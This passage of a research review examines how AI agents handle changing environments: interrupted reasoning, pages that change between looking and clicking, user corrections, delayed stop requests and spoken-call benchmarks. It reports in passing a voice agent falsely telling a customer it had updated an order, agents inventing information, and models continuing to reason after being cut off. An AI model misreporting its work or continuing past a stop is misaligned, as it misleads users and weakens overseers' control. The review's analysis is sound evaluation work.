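Temple also accounts for about four-fifths of the gain by another fast model, StartLux 4B, which used Jev's instructions unchanged. Its average rose from 12.22 to 25.05, and its Temple score rose from 2.04 to 64.51. StartLux 27B's average rose less, from 16.62 to 20.43, and its scores in Temple and Tetris fell.

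### Stopping, hurrying and taking in news

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from outside games in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* They interrupted models working on mathematics and programming problems between 10% and 90% of the way through the reasoning each model would normally do. Because they set these points by length of reasoning, a faster chip would give the same results.

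When the harness ended the reasoning early, the models often continued it inside the answer, which sometimes became ten times longer than usual. In programming tasks, they continued it in code comments. When told to answer faster, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once on the harder problems and gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell by up to 30% with this failure, which Wu and colleagues call panic.

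Asking a model to write less didn't prevent panic. When the instruction to hurry came 30% of the way through, Qwen3-8B panicked on 13.1% of hard mathematics problems with a prompt asking for very terse reasoning, and on 3.8% without that prompt.

Performance fell most, by up to 60%, when new information changed the problem late in the reasoning. The models often treated this information as suspect and kept solving the original problem. Adding a sentence, written as if it were the model's own thought, to confirm that the information came from the user eliminated the loss on the easier mathematics problems but only reduced it on harder ones.

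Most of these models have public weights, because companies' services generally don't let testers interrupt the reasoning, and none of the models had to act in a changing environment. But the study covers skills that an ordinary paused test doesn't test, since nobody interrupts the model. These skills can be measured without a running clock, because a tester can insert the interruption at a fixed point in the text.

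These skills could also come from the software that runs the model (the harness) rather than from training. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) proposes AsyncLLM, a harness that runs several copies of a model at once and lets them see each other's progress. The agent can then handle new input before it finishes its current reasoning, without any training for the task. To the extent that this works, the ability to respond in time depends on the harness as well as the model.

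### Would faster inference close the gap?

Faster inference would help. Slowing the world by a factor of 16 has the same effect as making every part of the response 16 times faster. In Aggarwal and Welleck's games, a 16-fold slowdown raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate more than fivefold, but even with a 64-fold slowdown, the model scored well below what it did when the games paused for its responses.

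This comparison assumes that the agent doesn't use the extra speed to think for longer. The number of updates that pass while a model generates its answer is $n/(vD)$, where $D$ is the interval between updates. If $v$ and $n$ both double, the model misses as many updates as before.

In the toy model of thinking time introduced earlier, decisions improve with thinking, but a changing world can make them worthless. This suggests how an agent should divide a gain in speed between thinking longer and acting sooner. Suppose the AI model in that example becomes ten times faster while the world changes at the same rate as before.

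| Use of the extra speed | Thinking time | Quality (paused clock) | Chance still valid | Value (running clock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 5.5 s | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Same reasoning, answered sooner | 0.55 s | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Same time, ten times the reasoning | 5.5 s | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Best division | 1.5 s | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The best agent does nearly three times as much reasoning as before and still answers much sooner. A developer who looked only at paused scores would choose the third row, which has the highest quality, and lose much of the benefit on a running clock.

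Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a harness with memory and several reasoning steps, which raised its median latency from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. In the cooperative version of their game, the harness improved Gemini's score on the paused clock, helped only slightly at 250 milliseconds, and hurt at 40 milliseconds. Qwen-3.5 9B, which took only 0.19 seconds even with the extra steps, improved from 0.06 to 0.13 on the paused clock and from zero to 0.05 at 250 milliseconds. These gains are small, but they fit the idea that longer reasoning helps when a model is already fast relative to its environment.

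As chips improve, developers could make models respond faster or have them reason for longer. Some developers already sell models for their speed, while benchmarks that pause as the model thinks reward longer reasoning. None of these experiments tracks whether response times have fallen as chips have improved, so they can't settle which use of better chips will prevail.

When agents compete, faster chips may speed up the environment as well as the agent, because opponents with the same chips would also move sooner. In *ROAR*'s four-player contest, Gemma-4 E4B scored 0.07 on the paused clock and 0.11 at 40 milliseconds, probably because delay hurt its stronger opponents more.

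## What happens when a page, a price or an instruction changes before the agent acts?

Most of a web page stays still, unlike a video game, where nearly everything moves. An agent that takes ten seconds to choose a click therefore usually finds the button where it was. Problems arise when something changes between looking and clicking, such as when an advertisement loads, a fare goes up, a login code expires, or the user asks for something else.

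### The check-to-use gap

The check-to-use gap is the time between an observation and the action based on it. It equals the action age when the agent chooses a click from the latest screenshot, but it is longer when the agent acts on something it read several steps earlier. Security researchers call the resulting flaw TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file and then opens whatever has that name a moment later, even if somebody has swapped the file in between.

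Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, applied the idea to agents that use a web browser. Write $s_c$ for the state of the page when the agent observes it, $s_u$ for its state when the action lands, and $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ for the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The flaw occurs when

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

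A change to the page is harmful only if the same action now refers to a different target. When a clock ticks in the corner of the page, for example, the click still reaches the right button.

A page can change between an agent's observation and its click without anyone intending harm. Jiang and colleagues give an example from the homepage of the news site Forbes. After the page finishes loading, the agent decides to click on a spot that lets it continue reading. While it is deciding, an advertisement loads and covers part of that spot. The click lands on the advertisement and opens the advertiser's page. A person would see the advertisement appear and avoid it, but the agent sees nothing between its observation and its click. The advertisement couldn't have appeared during that time if the clock had been paused.

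### Layout, data and expiring state

Jiang and colleagues sort such changes into three kinds. A layout change moves or covers something on the page, as the advertisement did. A data change leaves the button in place but changes the figure that justified pressing it. In one of their cases, the user wants a plane ticket for no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500, but the fare rises to $700 before it clicks "buy". Expiring state means that a step is valid only for a short time. An agent may read a one-time login code but submit it after it has expired. If the agent requests a new code and takes just as long, the same failure can repeat indefinitely.

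The formal condition fits some of these cases better than others. An advertisement that appears over a button clearly changes what a click refers to, and a new fare changes the value the purchase depends on. But when a code expires, the agent still types the same code into the same box and the server rejects it, which is closer to missing a deadline than to acting on the wrong target.

To test agents on all three, the researchers built DYNWEB, a benchmark with nine invented pages and five real websites. Each invented page comes with a simple instruction, a change that happens on a fixed schedule, and a rule for judging the result. The real sites are the rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, a share price on Yahoo Finance, the Bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people edit at once. Ten open-source agents attempted all 14 cases. These are the numbers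 of failures, counting each agent on each case once:

| Kind of change | Cases | Seven agents that click at a screen position | Three agents that click on a named page element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5 | 35 of 35 | 0 of 15 |
| Data | 7 | 49 of 49 | 21 of 21 |
| Expiring state | 2 | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 |

An agent that clicks at a position hits whatever is there when the click arrives. One that names an element in the page's code reaches that element even if it has moved, and usually gets an error if the element is gone. When the layout changes, how the agent acts seems to matter more than what it sees. Midscene, one of the ten, reads the structure of the page but clicks by position, and it failed every layout case. Naming the element doesn't help when the data changes, because the agent still presses the button it meant to press.

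Failure rates of 100% don't mean that agents usually fail on ordinary websites, because the invented pages change on a schedule designed to catch an agent between looking and acting. The results also record only whether a failure occurred, not the share of attempts that failed. Some of the real cases are nearly impossible to pass. The Bitcoin price changes every few seconds, so an agent that needs 5 to 15 seconds per step will almost always report an old price, usually without doing any harm. In the ticket case, the page that follows the click doesn't display the new fare, so the agent has no chance to notice its mistake.

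Jiang and colleagues don't report how the agents did on the same pages without the changes. But the tasks are so simple that other causes are unlikely to explain many failures, and the difference between clicking by position and clicking by element is what we would expect if timing caused them. DYNWEB is therefore good evidence that agents make errors that can't happen in the synchronous loop, though it is a poor guide to how common those errors are.

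### How long is the gap on a desktop?

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between each screenshot and the mouse or keyboard action that followed, for agents that control a whole computer. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.51 seconds across ten OSWorld tasks on a virtual machine, with a range from 3.18 to 13.23. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from roughly 4 to 9 seconds. The delay also depends on the task and the model. Claude averaged 4.06 seconds on a simple checkout page, while the delay in one trial with Qwen3.6-plus was 35.2 seconds.

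How much such a gap matters depends on how often the page changes in a way that affects the action. If such changes come at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, as in the toy model of thinking time, the chance of at least one in a gap of $g$ seconds is $1 - e^{-\lambda g}$. The following figures are an illustration that uses Xu's average gap and a task of 20 actions:

| Relevant changes | Chance per action | Chance in 20 actions |
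|---|---|---|
| One per minute | 10% | 89% |
| One per hour | 0.2% | 4% |

Neither Xu nor Jiang and colleagues measured how often a page, a price or an instruction changes before an agent acts on ordinary websites, so we can't tell from their results whether an agent that shops for an hour will encounter many such changes or almost none.

Xu also deliberately changed the screen one second after the screenshot, putting something else where the agent planned to click. On the checkout page, one such change redirected Claude's click in all 45 trials, GPT-4o's in 57.8% and Qwen3.6-plus's in none. The models aimed at slightly different points for the same button, and Qwen's clicks fell just outside the altered area, so the result doesn't show that Qwen was more careful.

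### Checking again just before the action

One remedy is to check for changes immediately before acting. Jiang and colleagues' system does this inside the browser. While the agent is deciding, the system records changes to the page's elements, text and sizes, but ignores purely cosmetic ones such as a new background colour. If the record is empty just before the action, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system cancels it and tells the user that the page has changed.

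The researchers tested the check on a sample agent from OpenAI, running each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed at least once in every case without the check, and never in 140 runs with it. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates made no difference, because a warning neither shortens the gap between looking at the page and acting nor gives the agent another look before it acts.

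An agent that never clicked anything would also get a perfect score, because Jiang and colleagues counted the failures that the check prevented, not the tasks that the agent completed. Stopping is the right outcome when the fare has gone above the limit. But when a login code has expired, cancelling the late attempt still leaves the user logged out, because the check can't make the agent any faster.

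Xu's check works on the whole desktop. It takes a new screenshot and compares it with the old one, first in a small area around the planned click and then across the rest of the screen. It also looks for suspicious new windows. It cancels the action if a difference exceeds a set threshold.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Xu |
|---|---|---|
| What the check compares | Page code and element sizes | Pixels and open windows |
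| Deliberate changes | No failures in 140 runs | Stopped 180 of 180 visible changes, 1 of 45 invisible ones |
| False alarms | Not measured | 0 in 30 trials |
| Added time | Under 0.05 s | Under 0.1 s |

The invisible changes alter how a web page works without altering how it looks. The screenshot comparison raised one alarm on them, but an unrelated browser animation triggered it, so in effect the comparison missed them all. A monitor inside the browser can catch such changes but misses a window that another program opens on top of the browser, which a screenshot comparison can catch. The 180 successes also come from a handful of designs repeated many times, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of change.

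False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than missed changes. Seeing no false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 10% per action. Even at 5%, an agent would have a 64% chance of stopping needlessly at least once in 20 actions. Xu also set the thresholds on a quiet desktop. Outside the area around the click, the check tolerates changes to 0.2% of the screen, equal to a square about 64 pixels wide on a 1,920 by 1,080 display. Many animated advertisements are larger than that and could set off false alarms.

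Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other moving parts can cause unnecessary pauses with their method too. If a page changes at random times, every three seconds on average, and any change cancels the pending action, an agent that needs ten seconds to decide would have about 96% of its actions cancelled. Checking for changes therefore suits a page that rarely changes, such as a bank transfer form, better than a page of live share prices.

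### The gap that remains

A page can still change between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues measured this remaining gap at about 0.13 seconds, compared with around ten seconds of deciding. They also worked out how often a change would slip through if it came at a moment within the usual range of decision times. If those times are spread evenly between 10 and 15 seconds, the chance is at most

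$$\frac{w}{b-a} = \frac{0.13}{15-10} = 2.6\%$$

where $w$ is the remaining gap and $a$ and $b$ are the shortest and longest decision times. That would be about 26 in 1,000. In two sets of 1,000 trials, only 2 and 3 changes got through. The shortfall is too large to be chance. Perhaps the decision times weren't spread evenly, or the part of the gap in which a change could do damage was shorter than 0.13 seconds. Either way, the risk from any single change is small, though an agent that takes thousands of actions a day would still be exposed to it.

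The page can still change between the check and the action unless both happen as one operation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a browser could accept an action with a condition, such as the target still being the same element, and carry it out only if the condition holds. This might also reduce false alarms, because the browser would check only what matters to that action. Browsers don't offer outside agents such an operation, and even if they did, the price on the page could differ from the price on the seller's server.

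Agents that use software tools instead of a screen have the same problem. An agent might find a free hour in a calendar and book a meeting after somebody else has taken the slot. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. They identified by hand 56 tasks in which an agent reads something that could go out of date before a later step relies on it. Nobody changed anything between the steps, so these are opportunities for failure rather than observed failures.

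An automatic detector found only 25% of these opportunities in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. It used information about what each tool does but not about what the user wanted. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced their number from 55 to 53.

Joining two tool calls into one operation worked far better. In the messaging tasks, it cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer read the first result before the second call began. For the same reason, the method doesn't suit tasks where the second call depends on the model's judgement. Software can join "find the address" and "send the message", but if the agent has to judge whether an email sounds urgent before it replies, joining the calls would prevent it from doing so.

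### News that arrives during a task

In the cases so far, the agent had no chance to see the change before it acted. Gaia2, the benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone, also tests how agents respond when they are told about a change. In one of its Adaptability tasks, the user is going to view a property with a friend. If the friend replies and suggests another property or time, the agent has to update the calendar.

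As in the cab example, if a reply arrives while the model is generating, the agent doesn't see it until its next step. An agent that books the old time and then moves the appointment can still fail, because the verifier requires the number of calls that change something to match the reference solution.

| Model | Adaptability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 19.2% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 30.2% |
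| GPT-5, high effort | 40.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 38.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 42.1% |

More thinking doubled GPT-5's score on the Adaptability tasks, although it lowered its score on the Time tasks described earlier. If most Adaptability failures came from acting too late, more thinking should have lowered that score too. The main difficulty therefore seems to be working out how the new information changes the plan, and a turn-based test that delivered the same messages between steps would probably catch most of these failures. Froger and colleagues compared the timed and instant modes only on the Time tasks, so their results don't directly confirm this.

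### When the user changes the request

A user may also realise that the request itself was wrong. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark built from 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. In each task, the user begins with a flawed request and later adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail. The harness lets the agent attempt the original request and counts its actions. It then replays the first 60% of those actions, inserts the user's message and lets the agent continue.

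Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 55% of the tasks when the user sent a message adding a requirement, and Mistral-Large-3 completed 22%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message. In runs without the message, Opus still met the final request 13% of the time.

This comparison shows that the agents used the new information, but not how much the interruption hurt their performance. Measuring that would require comparing these runs with runs in which the agent had the full request from the start. The same problem affects tasks with several messages. Opus scored 5% with no messages and 42% with three, because each message supplied something it needed.

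In one recorded failure, an agent acknowledged a correction but didn't act on it properly. The user had asked whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University would take longer, and by how much. After the agent entered a starting point, the user said the journey should begin at Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the "From" field, and the agent reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent changed the field and calculated the route again. The agent failed because it didn't revise its own earlier work, and the page didn't change by itself in either run. A test that pauses between steps was enough to expose this failure.

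Zou and colleagues always deliver the message between two actions, when the model isn't reasoning. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues described earlier, updates came during the reasoning, and the models often ignored them even though their instructions said updates might come. When the update arrived 30% of the way through the reasoning, roughly 80% of the resulting errors involved doubt about whether the update was correct, according to another model that classified the failures.

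A model that receives an update while reasoning doesn't always need to start again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, used at most 110% of its original reasoning when Wu and colleagues confirmed that the update was genuine, and its accuracy stayed about the same however late the update came. The smallest model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, handled updates poorly even on easy mathematics. Larger models in the same family did much better, so some of these failures may disappear as models improve. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues tested a correction that arrives while an agent is deciding whether to place an order. Wu and colleagues' models only solved written problems, while Zou and colleagues' agents acted on websites but never received new information while reasoning.

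### Does a correction or a stop request take effect in time?

A rough calculation suggests how long a correction might take. Suppose that a harness delivers messages only between model calls, as in Gaia2, and that each step takes as long as in Xu's measurements, with an average of 6.51 seconds and a standard deviation of 3.59. If the user writes at a random moment, the current step will on average continue for another

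$$\frac{E[L^2]}{2\,E[L]} = \frac{6.51^2 + 3.59^2}{2 \times 6.51} \approx 4.2 \text{ seconds}$$

where $L$ is the length of a step. This is more than half of 6.51 because a message is more likely to arrive during a long step than a short one. The agent then carries out the action it had already chosen. Only the next step, another 6.5 seconds on average, can take the message into account. The correction therefore takes effect after almost 11 seconds, with one unwanted action in between. If that action sends an email, the correction comes too late.

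Stopping the agent can be quicker, because the model doesn't have to process anything. A harness that receives a stop request can discard the next action. But if it passes the request to the model as another message, the same wait applies.

Relying on the model to stop itself is risky, because Wu and colleagues' models often carried on reasoning inside the answer after the harness cut them off. Even when told to reason tersely, Qwen3-8B wrote programming answers 6.27 times as long as usual when its reasoning was cut off 30% of the way through. This is only indirect evidence about stopping an agent, because the models had to answer immediately rather than abandon the task. None of these studies measured how long an agent working on a computer keeps acting after a user asks it to stop.

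### Which of these errors need a running clock?

A turn-based test can include changes, but their timing affects which errors it can catch. If the page changes after one action and before the next observation, the agent sees the new page and won't click where something used to be. The tester can catch that error without a running clock only by making the change after the agent observes the page and before its action takes effect. This would work for seven of DYNWEB's nine invented pages, those with layout and data changes, but not for the two with expiring codes, because that failure depends on how long the agent takes.

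| Error | Change between steps | Change after the observation | Running clock needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click lands on a late-loading advertisement | Misses it | Catches it | No |
| Agent buys after the price passes the limit | Misses it | Catches it | No |
| Login code expires during a single decision | Misses it | Misses it | Yes, or a simulated one |
| Agent leaves the old starting point on the map | Catches it | Not needed | No |
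| Agent doesn't adapt to a friend's reply | Catches most cases | Not needed | Only if the reply arrives too late to use |
| Model ignores an update during its reasoning | Misses it | Misses it | No, if the tester inserts it into the reasoning |
| Stop request takes effect too late | Misses it | Misses it | Yes |

Testers can change a page at the worst moment to see what the agent does. This doesn't measure how often such badly timed changes occur, which depends on the agent's speed and how frequently the page changes.

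## What do tests of spoken conversation find that text tests do not?

In a text chat, people press a key to send a message, and the agent reads the whole message at once. On a phone call, the agent has to guess from a pause whether the caller has finished or is only thinking. It also has to keep listening while it speaks, in case the caller interrupts. Engineers call a system full-duplex if it can listen and speak at the same time.

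Spoken conversation allows several errors that can't happen in a text chat. The agent may misjudge when the caller has finished, and either talk over them or leave a silence. When the caller interrupts, the agent may keep talking, or it may stop and then say nothing. It may also answer a cough, or a remark the caller makes to someone else in the room. A murmured "mm-hmm" is even harder to handle, because it sounds like an interruption but usually means "go on".

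### A call about a jigsaw puzzle

Ray and colleagues published the transcript of a three-minute retail call from τ-Voice. The customer, Mei Patel, wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct her address. The agent runs on Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash.

| Time | What happens | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0:08 | The agent says "Hello!" while Patel is explaining her problem | Talks over the caller |
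| 1:07 | Patel interrupts to say "Jigsaw first"; the agent stops, then says nothing for five seconds | Silence after an interruption |
| 1:22 | Patel says "Give me a moment" to somebody else; the agent tells her to take her time | Answers a remark meant for someone else |
| 1:53 | Patel says "Yeah, that's it"; the agent carries on talking | Fails to yield |
| 2:01 | Patel murmurs "mm-hmm"; the agent carries on talking | None |
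| 2:08 | Patel accepts the exchange; the agent says nothing for five seconds | Silence |

The last silence may be why the agent never exchanged Patel's puzzle. She moved on to her address. In a text chat, the agent would have had a turn to act as soon as she accepted.

The call would have failed anyway, because the task required four changes to the shop's records and the agent made only one, to the address on Patel's profile. It told her that it had also changed the address on an order, but it had not. Nobody was interrupting at that point and the agent answered promptly, so a text test could have caught this error.

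Even counting timing errors is difficult. The paper's main text lists five interruptions by the agent in this call, but a summary in its appendix lists two.

### The gap between text and speech

τ-Voice has 278 tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Ray and colleagues tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and compared them with two text models doing the same tasks in writing. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, and GPT-4.1 doesn't. These are the shares of tasks each model completed, with clear audio and callers who never interrupt:

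| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | xAI, voice | OpenAI, voice | Google, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 48% | 71% | 45% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 46% | 48% | 28% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 58% | 28% | 20% |
| Average | 85% | 54% | 51% | 49% | 31% |

In realistic conditions, with background noise, varied accents and callers who interrupt, the averages fell to 38% for xAI, 35% for OpenAI and 26% for Google.

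The best voice model trails GPT-5 by 34 points but GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, by only three. The near tie with GPT-4.1 comes partly from averaging across domains, so it doesn't show that missing reasoning explains the gap with GPT-5. In retail, all three voice models did worse than GPT-4.1 by statistically significant margins. In telecoms, xAI's model beat GPT-4.1 by 24 points.

The voice and text models also differ in more than timing. Their developers built them differently, they reason by different amounts, and the voice models have to recognise speech as well as time their replies. A cleaner test would give each voice model the same tasks in writing, but Ray and colleagues compared the voice models only with text models that came from other companies or were different versions. We therefore can't tell how much of the 34-point gap is due to timing.

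### How much of the gap is timing?

Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to the clean retail calls, which brought them closer to an answer. The table gives the change in the share of tasks completed, in percentage points.

| Added to clean calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and a poor line | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Varied accents | −1 | −11 | −18 | −10 |
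| Turn-taking: interruptions, murmurs, coughs and asides | −11 | −14 | +4 | −7 |
| All three | −15 | −26 | −10 | −17 |

Turn-taking alone lowered scores by seven points on average. xAI's model did slightly better with it, but that gain is probably chance. With 114 tasks per cell, the standard error of each model's difference is between six and seven points if the runs are independent. The average loss is just under two of its own standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. For comparison, the whole drop in retail from GPT-5 in text to the average voice model in realistic conditions is 43 points.

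Timing could account for fewer than seven of those points, because the condition includes coughs and asides, where part of the difficulty is working out whom the caller is talking to. It could also account for more, because the agent has to judge when the caller has finished in the clean calls too, and xAI's agent interrupted 44 times per 100 caller turns in those calls.

In realistic conditions, the three agents made very different timing errors:

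| Behaviour | OpenAI | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within two seconds of an interruption | 100% | 75% | 56% |
| Keeps talking through "mm-hmm" | 2% | 93% | 85% |
| Ignores a cough or sneeze | 5% | 58% | 34% |
| Ignores a remark to someone else | 10% | 21% | 45% |
| Interruptions per 100 turns by the caller | 14 | 84 | 21 |

OpenAI's agent appears to stop for almost any sound, so it scores perfectly on yielding to interruptions but terribly on continuing to talk when the caller says "mm-hmm". A benchmark that measured only interruptions would make it look much better than it is. xAI's agent interrupted most often but completed the most tasks, so an agent can be very annoying and still complete tasks if the caller is patient.

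Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed calls. Some came from tasks that two text models had completed but most voice models failed with clean audio. The others came from tasks that most voice models completed with clean audio but failed in realistic conditions. Two raters looked for the first critical error in each call.

| First critical error | Failed calls |
|---|---|
| Agent's logic, such as changing the wrong item | 29 |
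| Agent misheard the caller | 26 |
| Agent invented information | 12 |
| Agent didn't respond or didn't detect speech | 5 |
| Call ran out of time | 5 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake or ended the call early | 14 |

Only ten of the 91 failures fall into the two categories closest to timing, and some of those calls ran out of time because the agent talked too much. Most failures came from poor reasoning or mishearing. Names and email addresses caused particular trouble, because the agent can't do anything else until it identifies the caller.

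These labels may understate the effect of timing, though, because none of them covers talking over the caller or answering a cough. If such an error made a call fail, the raters had to put the failure in another category. In the jigsaw call, for example, the agent interrupted Patel while she was spelling her surname and heard only the "P". It asked for the rest and found her account. If it had searched for the wrong name instead, the raters would probably have labeled the failure as mishearing, even though bad timing caused it.

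### Did the voice models have too little time to think?

Time limits could also explain the logical errors. A text agent can think for 20 seconds without bothering anyone, but a caller who hears 20 seconds of silence may hang up. If developers make voice models reason less to avoid that silence, the models are already more prone to logical errors before a call starts.

Later results make it plausible that a lack of reasoning was a large part of the problem. According to Sierra's *tau voice benchmarking real time voice agents on real world tasks*, the best τ-Voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Sierra, the company where most of τ-Voice's developers work, credits the last 29 percentage points of that rise to a new xAI model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which reasons before it speaks.

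The size of that jump is doubtful. Doolpa's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026) attributes the 67.3% score to an xAI announcement. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave the same model 52.1%. In August 2026, Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Hits #1* reported that the model's successor had taken first place with 56.5%, which is lower than the score xAI had announced for version 1.0. These figures can't all come from comparable tests. Even 52% would be a clear improvement on the 38% that xAI's earlier model scored, although the two models may differ in more than their reasoning.

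The extra reasoning doesn't have to cause a long silence. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 takes 1.25 seconds to produce its first sound, compared with 2.33 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 at high reasoning effort. But the first sound may only be "let me check", so these figures don't show how long a caller waits for the answer.

If voice models make logical errors because they reason too little, a turn-based test could still catch those errors by running the same model with the same limit on reasoning. A text test misses them when it uses a slower model that callers wouldn't wait for. Researchers could measure the limit's effect directly by varying the reasoning effort of a single voice model and comparing callers who wait with callers who don't, but none of the spoken benchmarks described here does this.

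### Acting before the caller has finished

An agent can also act too soon. The Full-Duplex-Bench series has moved from testing timing alone to testing tasks where timing affects an action. Its first version, in 2025, tested how models handle pauses, murmurs and interruptions. Version 1.5 added overlapping speech, and version 2 added longer conversations led by an automated examiner.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 recordings of 12 people requesting things such as a flight search or a change of payment method. The speakers hesitate, pause and correct themselves. To fulfil each request, the agent must call the right software tools with the right details.

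Five of the six systems process speech directly. The sixth is cascaded, meaning one program turns speech into text, GPT-4o decides what to do, and another program reads the reply aloud.

| System | Tasks completed | Requests answered | Answers begun before the user finished | Average time to the useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 96% | 13.5% | 6.9 s |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 78% | 19.2% | 4.3 s |
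| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 92% | 14.1% | 7.3 s |
| Cascaded | 45% | 100% | 33.0% | 10.1 s |
| Grok | 43% | 94% | 25.5% | 6.7 s |
| Ultravox | 41% | 96% | 47.9% | 8.4 s |

The cascaded system always answers, but the user waits about ten seconds. Yet it started a third of its answers before the user had finished speaking. Waiting for each program to finish makes the system slow but doesn't help it recognise the end of a sentence.

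In one recording, acting early led to a wrong search. The speaker asks for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changes the destination to Milan and the date to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 began searching for Rome 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished. GPT-Realtime waited until 2.55 seconds after the speaker finished and searched for Milan on the right date. The usual text test can't produce this error, because the agent would see both corrections before it could act.

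The cascaded system also searched for Rome, although its search began 1.79 seconds after the speaker finished. Lin and colleagues explain that its transcription program had already finalized the first version of the request, so GPT-4o never received the correction. Across all recordings with such corrections, GPT-Realtime completed 59% of the tasks and the cascaded system 18%. These percentages are consistent with 10 and 3 successes out of 17, so they only roughly indicate the size of the difference.

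An early tool call isn't always harmful. Grok made one in 41.6% of cases but often didn't speak until the user had finished. Starting a flight search early does little harm if the agent can repeat it with the right city, but booking the ticket early could be more harmful.

Gemini Live 3.1 has the fastest average response time, but it said nothing in response to 22 requests. In 19 of those cases it still called tools, and in three it did everything correctly without telling the user. The silences were concentrated in the harder tasks, where it failed to answer 47% of requests. The average presumably leaves out unanswered requests, which would make Gemini look faster than it is.

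Response times also depend on the task. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 took 6.4 seconds on average to start speaking in these tests but 1.4 seconds in τ-Voice's realistic calls. One likely reason is that every request here requires at least one tool call, while many turns in a customer-service call need only a short reply. The tools themselves add no delay in either set of tests.

### Good timing doesn't mean that the agent does the job

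*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer voice systems in 3,825 simulated conversations. Five of its six settings are phone lines for banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and logistics. All five voice systems process speech directly, so the benchmark does not compare them with a cascaded system.

Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 completed the most tasks, 49%, followed by GPT-Realtime-2.1 with 43% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with 40%. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic completed only 1% but scored higher than Gemini on turn-taking, 0.57 out of 1 against 0.39. It was also the best at ignoring coughs and stray remarks, though an agent can do well on that measure by rarely acting at all.

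Across the five phone lines, the correlation between turn-taking and task completion was −0.06. Without Nova it was 0.26, which is still weak. Timing could still affect success, because the turn-taking score measures only some kinds of timing. It also penalizes an agent for going quiet during a lookup, even if the lookup solves the caller's problem. *DuplexAct-Bench* (2026) scores what an agent says separately from when it says it, over 1,290 trials, so a well-timed but useless reply at least isn't mistaken for a good one.

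Bhosale and colleagues also found that these newer systems still make errors in recognising speech, with a word error rate of 17.1% for spoken credentials such as account numbers. A text test would miss these errors too, but they come from the audio rather than from running in real time.

The sixth setting, Pathfinding, comes closest to a world that keeps changing. The agent has a map and guides a pedestrian by phone through an eight-by-eight grid of streets. It can look up the pedestrian's approximate location but not which way they are facing. The pedestrian can keep moving during the conversation, so "turn left" may be right when the agent plans it but wrong by the time the pedestrian hears it.

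In the noisy version, the walker failed to arrive in 110 of 225 conversations, and 104 of these ended at the 20-minute limit. The simulated clock doesn't count the time the agent's model takes to compute, so slow computation didn't cause these timeouts. The agents were at least 93% accurate about the walker's location, but their accuracy about the walker's direction ranged from 22% to 93%. Many conversations apparently ran out of time because the agent got the walker lost. A turn-based version might catch many of these failures, but Bhosale and colleagues didn't run one.

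### Simulated, recorded and live callers

The results also depend on the simulated caller. Bhosale and colleagues kept GPT-Realtime-2.1 as the agent and changed only the language model that wrote the caller's words. Task completion was 27% with one model, 38% with another and 58% with a third, over 45 conversations each. That 31-point range is more than four times the average effect of turn-taking in τ-Voice. Differences between callers could therefore explain why different testers report such different scores for the same voice agent, though nobody has shown that they do.

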